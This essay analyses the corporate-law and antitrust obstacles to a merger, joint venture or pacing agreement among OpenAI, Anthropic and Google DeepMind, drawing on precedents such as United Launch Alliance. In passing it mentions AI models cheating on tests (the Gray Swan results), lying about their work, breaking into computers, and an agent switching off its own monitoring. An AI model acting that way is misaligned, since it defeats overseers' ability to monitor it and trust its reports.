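### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so it has no shareholders or market price of its own. Alphabet's board would decide what to do with it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so the board would be unlikely to part with the lab against their wishes.

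Alphabet could sell the lab for cash or for shares in the merged company. It would probably not need a shareholder vote, since Delaware law requires one only when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets. But Google uses Gemini models throughout its search engine and other products, so it would become a customer of its former lab and would want a long licence to the models before it agreed to sell.

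Alphabet could instead spin DeepMind out by giving its own shareholders stock in a new company, which would then merge with the others. American tax law makes this expensive unless those shareholders end up with more than half of the merged company. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $2.85 trillion, so in a three-way merger the parties would have to value DeepMind at more than that to avoid the tax.

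A joint venture would suit Alphabet better. It could contribute the weights of its frontier models and the researchers who train them, and keep its other businesses. Its partners would need Google to promise not to build another frontier lab. This promise would matter more from Google than from anyone else because Google designs its own AI chips and has the money and data centres to start again.

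### What directors owe shareholders

Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, and its directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They could approve a merger for safety's sake if they honestly believed it protected the long-term value of the shares, for example because an AI disaster would bring ruinous lawsuits. Delaware courts rarely overrule directors who are well informed and have no personal stake in the outcome. But the directors could not accept a worse deal for shareholders simply because it would benefit humanity.

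Courts look more closely at directors' decisions when shareholders are about to give up control, as in a sale for cash. Directors must then seek the best price reasonably available, under a rule from a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon. The rule usually doesn't apply to an all-share merger if the combined company has no controlling shareholder, because shareholders could still receive a premium for control in a later sale.

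Anthropic's directors have more freedom, because a public benefit corporation must also weigh its public purpose and the people it affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, so its directors could accept a lower price for a merger they thought would make AI safer. A court would uphold an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it.

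The public purpose does not oblige them to merge, though. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, so a member of the public who thought the race was reckless could not use this law to force the labs to merge. In a listed company, the shareholders suing need to hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors face a different test because they must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. They would have to ignore a merger's effect on the share price if it counted as a safety question, but consider that effect if it were an ordinary business decision. A merger of two trillion-dollar companies is obviously both, and a shareholder who lost money would say that the board had picked the wrong category.

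If each company were worth $1.5 trillion and the terms of a merger cost its shareholders 5 percent of that, they would lose $75 billion. Under the three tests, Alphabet's directors would need a business reason to accept that loss, Anthropic's could accept it in exchange for greater safety, and OpenAI's might have to ignore it.

### Dividing the shares

In an all-share merger, the owners of each company swap their shares for shares in the combined one. At the target valuations reported in October 2026, $1.4 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the combined company would be worth $3.4 trillion. OpenAI's owners would get about 41 percent of it and Anthropic's owners about 59 percent. A shareholder with 26 percent of OpenAI would have about 11 percent of the combined company.

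Both companies fell short of those valuations. OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price (AP, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*). Its first trade, at $111.50 a share, briefly took it above $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), but the shares closed the next day at $88.91, which values the company at about $1.6 trillion.

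| Valuations used | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI owners' share | Anthropic owners' share | Share of a 26% holder of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in October 2026 | $1.4 trillion | $2 trillion | 41% | 59% | 10.7% |
| Anthropic's first trade, 19 November | $1.25 trillion | $2 trillion | 38% | 62% | 10.0% |
| Anthropic's close, 20 November | $1.25 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 44% | 56% | 11.4% |

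OpenAI's owners would have gained more than five percentage points of the merged company by waiting one day. The two sides would therefore argue about which day's price to use. They would also argue about whether to trust OpenAI's valuation, because the investors who set it bought less than 1 percent of the company, and private investors often get special terms that inflate the headline figure.

OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about how to measure revenue. 新智元 reports that OpenAI accuses Anthropic of inflating its revenue by counting the full value of contracts sold through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only the net amount. Anthropic replies that it follows standard accounting rules. In a merger, the choice of method would affect how many shares each side received.

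Adding Google DeepMind would make the division of ownership much more arbitrary, since it has no valuation. If the three companies valued it at $2 trillion, OpenAI's owners would get 26 percent of the merged company, Anthropic's 33 percent and Alphabet 41 percent. Alphabet's existing stake in Anthropic would bring its total to almost 46 percent, while a shareholder with 26 percent of OpenAI would have less than 7 percent of the merged company.

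### Who would control the merged company

The companies and their owners would have to agree separately on who controls the merged company, because dividing the shares would not settle it. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, the trust elects most of the directors and the founders hold most of the general votes. These rights cannot all carry over into one company, because only one body can choose a majority of the board.

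The Foundation would give up the most. It now controls a company worth over a trillion dollars. After a merger with Anthropic, it might own about a tenth of a larger company and have to bargain for every board seat. One compromise would be a nine-member board, with four directors from the Foundation, four from the trust and a ninth whom both accept. The ninth director would have the deciding vote when the two sides disagreed about training or releasing a model. The Foundation would lose its sole right to appoint directors, a change that requires another notice to the attorneys general, and Anthropic's founders would have to give up or share their 50.1 percent.

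If Alphabet joined with 46 percent of the ordinary voting shares, it could win most shareholder votes without a majority, because many small shareholders don't vote. The other parties would probably insist on capping its votes, as Intelsat's members did with their largest investor. The parties would also have to choose one chief executive. That choice was easy in 2023, because OpenAI's board had just removed Altman from the job.

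### Willingness

The companies are behaving as though they mean to win the race separately. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to reach recursive self-improvement and a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. He concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Investors have just paid $81 billion for shares in a company with that plan, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the same kind of investor. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes the two companies' rivalry as "intense" and suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without it.

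Their work on the Standards Authority shows that they can agree on some common rules despite this. But each lab can leave a standards body and carry on with its own models, while a merger is very hard to undo.

Money may be a smaller obstacle than it looks. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and the OpenAI Foundation is a charity. So the people with the most power over a merger have motives besides getting rich. If they refuse, it will more likely be because they trust themselves with superintelligence more than they trust the other side, which a better price would not change.

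Google and Anthropic look like the easiest pair to merge. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents chips to it and paid about $10 billion for more of its stock in November. OpenAI might become more willing to merge if it fell behind or struggled to raise money. Its last funding round was smaller and at a lower valuation than it had wanted. But if OpenAI were weaker, its rivals would have less reason to offer it an equal share.

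## Whether antitrust law would allow a merger

American competition authorities could challenge the merger under section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, the main American merger law, which prohibits an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the words "may be", the government needs to prove only a reasonable probability of harm and can act before prices rise. Section 7 applies to joint ventures as well as full mergers, so the labs could not avoid it by combining only their frontier training.

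### How a US merger review works

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's antitrust division of most deals worth more than about $130 million, then wait 30 days before completing them. The two agencies decide between themselves which will investigate. If the investigators are worried, they issue a "second request" for internal documents and data, which can run to millions of pages. The companies then can't complete the deal until 30 days after both have complied, and they usually sign a timing agreement that gives the agency longer. A serious investigation takes about a year.

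After its review, the agency can let the deal go ahead, negotiate conditions or sue for an injunction. The FTC used to hold a second trial before its own administrative judge, but under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, it now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

In court, the government usually starts by showing that the merger would greatly increase concentration in some market. That creates a presumption that the merger is illegal. The companies can answer with evidence that the market shares are misleading, and if their evidence is good enough, the government has to prove the likely harm in other ways. Many companies give up before a trial because they can lose financing and staff during the delay.

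Until the review ends, the merging companies must keep acting as competitors. If OpenAI and Anthropic began to plan training runs together while they waited for approval, that would be "gun-jumping", and the government could seek a fine for each day it continued. The record penalty, which three oil companies agreed to pay in January 2025, is only $5.6 million, but customers or the government could also sue the labs over the coordination itself. The wait is a serious problem for a merger meant to slow a race, because the labs would have to keep racing for another year or so. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027.

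### Measuring concentration

The agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal firms has an HHI of 100. When two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² is 2ab more than a² + b².

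The current thresholds come from the two agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. Under the previous guidelines, from 2010, the figures were 2,500 and 200, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024). The agencies also presume harm if the merged firm would have more than 30 percent of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100.

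Many lawyers expected the Trump administration to drop the 2023 merger guidelines, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). But Ferguson's memo to FTC staff, *Merger Guidelines* (2025), confirmed that they remained in effect, and the agencies have not replaced them since. The guidelines do not bind judges, but the first two courts to examine them focused on the HHI thresholds and seemed to accept those thresholds, according to Steptoe's *The New Merger Guidelines*.

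In an illustrative market where four labs have shares of 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent, the HHI is 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 225 = 2,750. If the three largest merge, the new company has 85 percent, and the HHI is 7,225 + 225 = 7,450. The increase of 4,700 is 47 times the threshold. Even a merger of the two smallest labs would raise the index by 600, so the agencies would presume any merger in this market to be illegal.

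### Which market to measure

Nobody has published reliable market shares for frontier AI, partly because it is unclear what the market is. To define a market, the agencies imagine a single company that sells every product in a proposed group. The group counts as a market if that company could profitably raise prices by about 5 percent or make the products worse by a similar amount. If too many customers would switch to something outside the group, the agencies have to widen it.

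The table shows the HHI for four possible markets. All the shares are invented, though they reflect that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

| Market | Illustrative shares | HHI before | HHI if OpenAI and Anthropic merge | HHI if Google DeepMind joins them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | OpenAI 50%, Google 25%, Anthropic 5%, four others 5% each | 3,250 | 3,750 | 6,500 |
| Business access to the strongest models | Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, two others 10% each | 2,450 | 4,200 | 6,600 |
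| All models that businesses use, including downloadable ones | Anthropic 15%, OpenAI 10%, Google 10%, thirteen others 5% each | 750 | 1,050 | 1,550 |
| Frontier training | Google 30%, OpenAI 25%, Anthropic 15%, two others 15% each | 2,200 | 2,950 | 5,350 |

OpenAI and Anthropic would have their strongest case if the court used the widest market, where their merger would not be presumed illegal. A three-way merger would be presumed illegal even in that market, because the merged company would have a 35 percent share. To argue for the widest market, OpenAI and Anthropic could point to the American companies that already use cheap Chinese models. The government would probably reply that a bank that uses Claude to write software would pay 5 percent more rather than switch to a weaker model, and that the narrower business market is therefore the right one.

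Frontier training is the hardest of the four to fit into antitrust law, because labs do not sell training runs to anyone. They compete there through research, which courts can take into account. In a 2023 case over the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the test developer Grail, a federal appeals court accepted the FTC's market for the research, development and sale of early cancer tests, although most of the rival tests were not yet on sale. For AI labs, a court might have to estimate market shares from computing power or research spending.

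The government needs to show a loss of competition in only one market, because section 7 covers "any line of commerce". It could also rely less on market shares and show that the merging companies compete directly, which is a separate ground for concern in the 2023 guidelines. The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic that Reuters described in June would be helpful evidence, as would any internal messages about beating the other lab to a release.

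### Efficiencies, failing firms and new competitors

Companies can defend a merger by arguing that it would make them more efficient. They have to show that the gains are real, that they could not get them without merging, and that enough of the benefit would reach customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could say they would pay for one large training run instead of two. But they could save some of that money by sharing a data centre, and a merged company with few rivals would have little reason to pass the rest on to customers. Federal appeals courts have been sceptical of this defence and have yet to allow an otherwise illegal merger because of it.

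Another difficulty is that a merger for safety would mainly help by delaying the release of models so that they could be tested more. Antitrust lawyers consider it a textbook harm when a company releases less and improves its products more slowly because it has no rival.

The failing-firm defence allows a merger if one company would otherwise go out of business. The company must be unable to pay its debts or reorganise in bankruptcy, and it must have looked in good faith for a buyer that would harm competition less. Neither lab is close to failing, as investors value each at more than a trillion dollars.

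A lab in decline might be able to make a weaker version of the argument. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed the purchase of a coal producer because the producer had already promised most of its reserves to customers, so its past sales overstated its strength as a future competitor. A lab that had lost its supply of chips could argue something similar, but it would hardly be competing any more, so buying it would do little for safety.

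The companies could also argue that new competitors would soon appear, but they would have to show that entry would be quick, likely and large enough to replace the lost competition. AI has better examples of new entry than most industries. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years its models were competing with the leaders'. But entry has become much more expensive since then.

This defence would be awkward for labs that wanted to merge for safety. They would have to persuade the judge that newcomers could catch up within a couple of years, but one of the main premises of their safety argument is that the merged lab would be far enough ahead to slow down.

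### Why safety is not a defence

The leading case on safety and competition is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Justice Department sued because the rule prevented clients from comparing prices. The society answered that price competition would push engineers to do less careful work, and that people would die when badly designed structures failed.

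The engineers' argument is very close to the argument that racing makes AI labs careless. The Court held that companies cannot defend a restriction on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", since Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the antitrust laws. It therefore did not consider whether the engineers were right. An industry with special reasons to be an exception has to persuade Congress.

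The engineers' case was about an agreement among competitors, which falls under the Sherman Act of 1890, but the rule for mergers is much the same. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Court held that an anticompetitive merger is illegal even if it seems beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits".

A hospital case from Idaho shows how strictly judges apply this. The St. Luke's health system bought a large medical practice in Nampa. The trial judge praised the purchase as an attempt to improve care and thought it would probably succeed, but he still ordered St. Luke's to undo it. In 2015 an appeals court upheld the order, holding that better service to patients was not enough without evidence that the merger would help competition.

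The labs' best reply would be that safety is part of product quality. Customers want a model that does not break into other companies' computers or lie about what it has done, and a merged lab might have more time to build one. The labs would then have to explain why competition fails to produce something that customers want. The Gray Swan results would weaken that argument, because rates of cheating varied widely between labs, so a customer who cares about this can already choose a model that cheats less.

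They could add that the people most at risk from a catastrophe are not customers and cannot protect themselves by switching models. This is a good economic argument for intervention but a weak legal defence, because the Court rejected the engineers' argument even though a falling bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

A bolder argument for the merger is that an AI disaster could destroy the market, so merging now would preserve competition in the long run. To assess this, a judge would need to estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the merger, and the estimates of researchers who study the question full time differ enormously. A court seems unlikely to set aside a strong presumption against the merger on that basis.

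But companies do not need a legal defence if the government decides not to fight the merger. The FTC made that choice in 2006 for the only two American companies that could launch the government's heaviest satellites.

### United Launch Alliance

In the 1990s, the US Air Force paid Boeing and Lockheed Martin to develop new rockets, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed's Atlas V. It expected a boom in commercial satellites to keep both companies busy. By 2000, forecasters no longer expected that boom, and the Air Force became the main customer. In May 2005, the companies agreed to combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture called United Launch Alliance (ULA).

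The FTC's staff thought the venture was probably illegal. In a July letter to the Pentagon, Moiseyev (2006), who led the investigation, wrote that it would "unambiguously" create a monopoly. A new competitor would need many years and more than a billion dollars to develop a rocket, and the government would buy only from companies with a record of success. Boeing and Lockheed claimed that the venture could save the government about $150 million a year. Moiseyev doubted that the government would receive much of those savings once it had no other supplier.

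The companies also argued that they hardly competed any more. The Pentagon was dividing launches between them and paying their fixed costs, because national policy required two kinds of rocket in case one was grounded. Moiseyev replied that each company could still win extra launches by being more reliable, and that the arrangement was due to end in 2011, when the government might seek competing bids again.

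The Department of Defense (2006) accepted much of this. In its August letter, it acknowledged that, on the most negative view, ULA would almost certainly raise prices in the long run and slow innovation, and it agreed that the savings were too small to justify those harms. It supported the venture because it expected launches to be more reliable. Crews that launch more often make fewer mistakes, and there were too few launches to keep two crews in practice. A single team could also fix problems faster. When the Delta IV had a battery fault, the solution was to use Lockheed's batteries, but the two companies took more than two months to work out the contract.

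The FTC approved the venture in October 2006 by five votes to none. According to its analysis in the Federal Register (2006), it made no attempt to repair the loss of competition between Boeing and Lockheed. It imposed conditions that dealt only with side effects:

- ULA had to work on equal terms with every company that built satellites for the government, including rivals of its parents.
- Boeing and Lockheed had to give other rocket companies fair consideration when a satellite contract included the launch.
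- All three companies had to protect the confidential information of outside firms, with separate buildings and limits on moving staff between projects.

A compliance officer chosen by the Secretary of Defense could inspect the companies and interview their employees.

Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour voted for the deal reluctantly. She wrote that, on competition grounds alone, she would have had to challenge it, but that she lacked the technical expertise to second-guess the Pentagon. She was also uneasy that an independent agency was handing so much of its oversight to the executive branch.

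SpaceX, which had not yet reached orbit, objected in its *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006) that the ULA venture broke antitrust law and that nobody had substantiated the security benefits. The FTC (2007) rejected SpaceX's proposed remedies, one of which would have made ULA give up at least some of its subsidies, and made the order final.

#### What the labs could take from the case

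The Pentagon and the FTC's commissioners explained the decision differently, and their explanations have different implications for AI. The Pentagon wrote that national security outweighed the loss of competition. If that is why the merger was allowed, the FTC will accept harm to competition for a more important public goal, and preventing an AI catastrophe could be another. Kovacic (2007) explained the vote in more ordinary terms in *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, which two other commissioners joined. He wrote that a claimed national security benefit should be tested by its effect on price, quality and innovation, and that ULA passed because practice would make its launches more reliable. Under that test, AI labs would have to prove that their merger would produce a better model.

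The AI labs would find it harder to justify a merger than Boeing and Lockheed Martin did when they combined their rocket launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA). ULA's reliability depended on doing the same work more often, and the Pentagon had launch records from 1973 to 2003 to support that claim. A merged AI lab would promise to release models less often, and there is no comparable record showing that this makes models safer. Demand for launches had also collapsed before the ULA merger, while demand for AI is growing fast.

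Most importantly, the US government was the main customer for the rockets and had itself asked for the monopoly. It could audit ULA's costs and pay for any harm out of its own budget. AI labs sell to businesses and individuals around the world, who would pay the higher prices without a say in the merger.

The government also rejected General Dynamics' 2001 bid for Newport News Shipbuilding, a similar deal that would have created a monopoly in nuclear ships. The Pentagon opposed the deal because it saw no security benefit that required giving up competition. Kovacic thought the government should normally preserve at least two suppliers of every weapon system. On that principle, officials might accept a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic more readily if Google stayed out, although the merged company and Google could still race each other.

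#### How the monopoly turned out

ULA delivered the reliability it had promised. The GAO (2014), which audits federal spending for Congress, credited the launch programme with "unprecedented mission success", but also found that the Pentagon had so little information about costs that it may have been unable to negotiate fair prices. At a 2014 Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-762*), a senator praised the rockets' safety record but complained that the launch budget had grown by 60 percent in three years, for about six launches a year.

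ULA was the Air Force's only launch provider for a decade, until SpaceX broke the monopoly. Officials estimate that the return to competition saved $7.1 billion between 2012 and 2021, according to GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025). The estimate comes from the people who ran the new programme, so it may be too high, but competition almost certainly saved money.

The result is encouraging for a merger in one respect, since a monopoly under close supervision became very reliable. But nobody was trying to slow rocket development, and the government welcomed a newcomer that caught up. For a merged lab using its lead to test its models, a newcomer like SpaceX would be the main danger.

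### What American officials would probably do

The agencies would have a strong legal case against any merger among the three leading labs. The White House has more influence over whether they would bring it than it had a few years ago.

In late June 2026, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the antitrust division without formally announcing it or consulting the Senate, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. In September he defended the role of political appointees, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials (Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*). The FTC is no longer much of an alternative. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has left it as beholden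 to the White House as the Justice Department is.

Political control has already affected a large technology merger. In 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment, then settled shortly before trial. The department soon dismissed two senior antitrust officials who had opposed the settlement, and one of them said publicly that lobbyists had influenced it.

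The agencies have also become friendlier to mergers in general. The Justice Department introduced narrower document requests and a new model timetable in July 2026. Lawyers at Paul Weiss read the changes as a "commercially friendly stance", according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*. Federal officials settled several merger cases in the first half of the year.

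If the president wanted the labs to merge, the Justice Department or the FTC would probably find a way to allow it, most likely with conditions like ULA's. If the president opposed the merger or disliked one of the companies, officials could challenge it under the 2023 guidelines without stretching the law. The labs would have to win the president's support and keep it for a year or more.

The labs would also have to worry about the next president, because the government can sue to break up a company years after allowing a merger. In 2020 the FTC sued to make Meta sell Instagram, which it had let the company buy in 2012. The FTC lost the case in 2025. In one way, a merged AI lab would be unusually easy to split, because each half could take a copy of the model, but splitting it would restart the race between them.

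### Who else could stop the deal

State attorneys general can ask a federal court to block a merger even if federal regulators have approved it, and they have been doing so more often. In the first half of 2026, they challenged the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of its rival Tegna and Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*. They later settled the case over Paramount's $110 billion deal (Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*). California's attorney general would be the most likely opponent of an AI merger. The office already supervises the OpenAI Foundation's charitable assets, so it could challenge a merger under both antitrust and charity law.

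Private plaintiffs can sue too, but they have to show that the loss of competition would hurt them. Business customers who expected higher prices would qualify. A rival such as xAI would have more trouble, because higher prices at the merged lab would help xAI win customers. It would have to argue that the merged lab could shut it out, for instance by taking most of the available chips. In September 2026 a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

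The European Commission reviews mergers of companies with large enough sales in the European Union, wherever they are based. Unlike the American agencies, it can block a merger itself, leaving the companies to appeal to the EU's courts. Its newly adopted guidelines apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027 and give more weight to innovation, investment and industrial scale, according to Business Quarter's *Europe overhauls its corporate merger guidelines* (2026). In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May described the draft as an adjustment rather than a radical change.

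The labs could use the new language to argue that pooling their computing power would speed up research, but that would contradict their promise to slow down. The Commission also has little reason to want a bigger American AI company, since European companies would have fewer suppliers and would depend more on one of them.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can also prohibit a merger. It looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and at Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and decided that none met the legal conditions for a merger investigation. The case for investigating a merger of the labs themselves would be much clearer.

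British law could accommodate a merger for safety, because ministers can take over a merger decision if it involves a public interest listed in the law, and they can add to the list with Parliament's approval. In the 2008 financial crisis, they added the stability of the financial system and let Lloyds TSB buy a failing rival, HBOS, despite the competition authority's concerns. A government convinced of the danger could add AI safety in the same way. It would need to be very sure, because Lloyds itself needed a government rescue within months.

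China can review foreign mergers if at least two of the companies have substantial sales there. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so a merger between them might fall below the usual threshold, but Chinese officials can also demand a review of smaller deals. In 2018 the American chipmaker Qualcomm gave up its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch company NXP because China had not approved it, although every other authority had. Qualcomm earned most of its revenue in China, so it could not ignore the government there. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably go ahead without Chinese approval, but doing so would confirm Beijing's suspicion that the merger was aimed at China.

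## Joint work short of a merger, and the dispute over an exemption

Labs that never merge can still break antitrust law by making agreements with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, because such agreements almost never do any good. These "per se" violations include fixing prices, limiting output and dividing up customers. A plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement, and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. The Justice Department can also prosecute the people responsible, who face up to ten years in prison.

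Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm in some market, for example that models improved more slowly. The companies can answer that the agreement also helps competition, say by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Most plaintiffs fail at the first step, so the choice of test often decides the case.

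Customers who win can collect three times their loss. Suppose 20 million Americans pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a jury finds that an agreed slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. They have lost $240 million a year, and the companies owe them $720 million for each year of the slowdown. The customers could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

### Why sharing research is easier to defend than slowing down

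Suppose Anthropic finds a way to detect when an agent is about to switch off its own monitoring, and gives the method to OpenAI and Google. All three can sell a safer product and none has agreed to limit its own work, so a plaintiff would struggle to show harm to competition. The labs would still have to avoid discussing prices, release dates and the size of their next training runs, because rivals who know these things can coordinate without a formal agreement.

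If the same three labs agreed that nobody would release a stronger model before June, their customers would get less than competition would have given them. Regulators have treated similar agreements as illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog, partly by agreeing on dates before which none of them would install it. The carmakers settled without admitting the conspiracy. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

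Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that protected the public, the labs would be holding back technology that endangers it. That is a big moral difference, but it may not matter legally. American courts have not yet ruled on an agreement to slow down AI. They usually apply the rule of reason to unfamiliar kinds of agreement, which would help the labs, but under that test they count only benefits to competition. The Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the engineers' society rules out the argument that competition itself is dangerous.

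The labs' best precedent is probably a case about student grants. In 1991 the Justice Department sued MIT and the eight Ivy League universities, which had agreed to award financial aid only according to need and to offer the same student roughly the same deal. MIT argued that this left more money for poorer students. In 1993 an appeals court told the trial judge to take the argument seriously, partly because the agreement might give more students a real choice of university. The labs could similarly argue that customers will not buy AI agents unless they trust them, but that would be harder to argue while AI sales are growing fast.

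A common set of tests that every model must pass before release falls between sharing and slowing down. Such tests delay some products, but customers can also learn from them which ones are safe. The labs would have a good defence if the tests were public, open to outsiders and strictly about safety, but a much weaker one if the tests suited the companies that wrote them. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its code. The steel makers said plastic was a fire hazard, but they lost the lawsuit that followed.

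### A joint venture, and one lab assisting another

A joint venture for frontier training would need to satisfy both section 1 of the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act's merger rules. If the parents pooled their money, researchers and risk, a court would judge the venture under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that a lawful joint venture may price its own product as a single company could. By the same logic, a venture owned by OpenAI and Anthropic could decide on its own to test a base model for another six months. But the Court added in 2010 that parents with separate businesses can still conspire through a venture they control, so a delay that mainly protected ChatGPT and Claude from competition could be challenged.

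The larger problem is that the venture would be useful for safety only if the parents also agreed not to train frontier models of their own, since otherwise the race would continue. That promise restricts what they do outside the venture, so they would have to show that it is necessary for the venture. They could argue that without it, each parent would save its best ideas for itself.

The record companies PolyGram and Warner made a weaker version of that argument in the 1990s. They jointly released an album of a Three Tenors concert and agreed not to discount or advertise the Three Tenors albums each already sold, saying the older albums would take sales from the new one. The FTC ruled against them, and an appeals court agreed in 2005. The labs' promise has a better justification, because the parents might otherwise withhold ideas from the venture, but it also removes far more competition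 than a pause in discounts and advertising.

The legal risk in OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and start assisting depends on how OpenAI keeps it. Section 1 requires an agreement, so OpenAI could, on its own, abandon its attempt to build AGI at any time and publish its safety research for everyone. But the "case-by-case agreements" that the Charter expects could violate Section 1.

In 1980 two companies that prepared law students for the bar exam agreed that one would leave Georgia in return for a share of the other's revenue there. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the deal was illegal on its face. If Anthropic paid OpenAI to stand aside, or gave it a share of future profits, the arrangement would look much like this one.

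OpenAI would be safer if it stopped first and then offered help without promising to stay out. But it could then come back at any time, so Anthropic could not rely on having the extra months for testing. Handing over model weights or a whole research team could also count as an acquisition, which would be subject to merger control.

### The existing legal routes

Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, writes in the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room to work together on safety than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Existing law offers several kinds of protection, though none was designed for a slowdown.

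The simplest option is a business review letter from the Justice Department. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the antitrust division says whether it currently intends to sue. It can still sue later, but according to its own rules it has never brought criminal charges after a favourable letter if the companies told it everything. During the pandemic it promised answers within a week, and in 2020 it let several drug companies share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. A letter does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.

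The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection against private lawsuits. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, customers who sue can recover only their actual loss instead of three times as much. In the chatbot example above, damages would fall from $720 million to $240 million. Congress passed the original Act in 1984, when it was worried about Japanese competition, and later extended it to joint production and to bodies that set standards.

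The Act's definitions leave out most of what a merger-like venture would need. They exclude agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic could register a joint safety laboratory, but a promise to give up their own frontier training would probably fall outside the Act. The planned Standards Authority could qualify as a standards body if its procedures were open and balanced, but the Act would protect only the authority, not the participating labs.

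The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, has urged the antitrust agencies to go further and presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition if they keep to activities such as research and testing. That would give joint safety work more legal protection, but it would not protect an agreement to slow down AI development.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives stronger protection. Much of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but section 708 is exempt from the expiry clause and remains in force. It lets the president, or a delegated official, bring companies together to make a "voluntary agreement" if there may be a direct threat to national defence. The government must run the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Companies that keep to the approved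 plan have a defence against federal, state and private antitrust suits. An agreement lasts up to five years.

Officials have generally used section 708 to increase supply, for instance of medical goods in 2020 or cargo ships in wartime. It might cover a pacing agreement if the president decided that uncontrolled AI threatened national defence. It would not allow the companies to merge.

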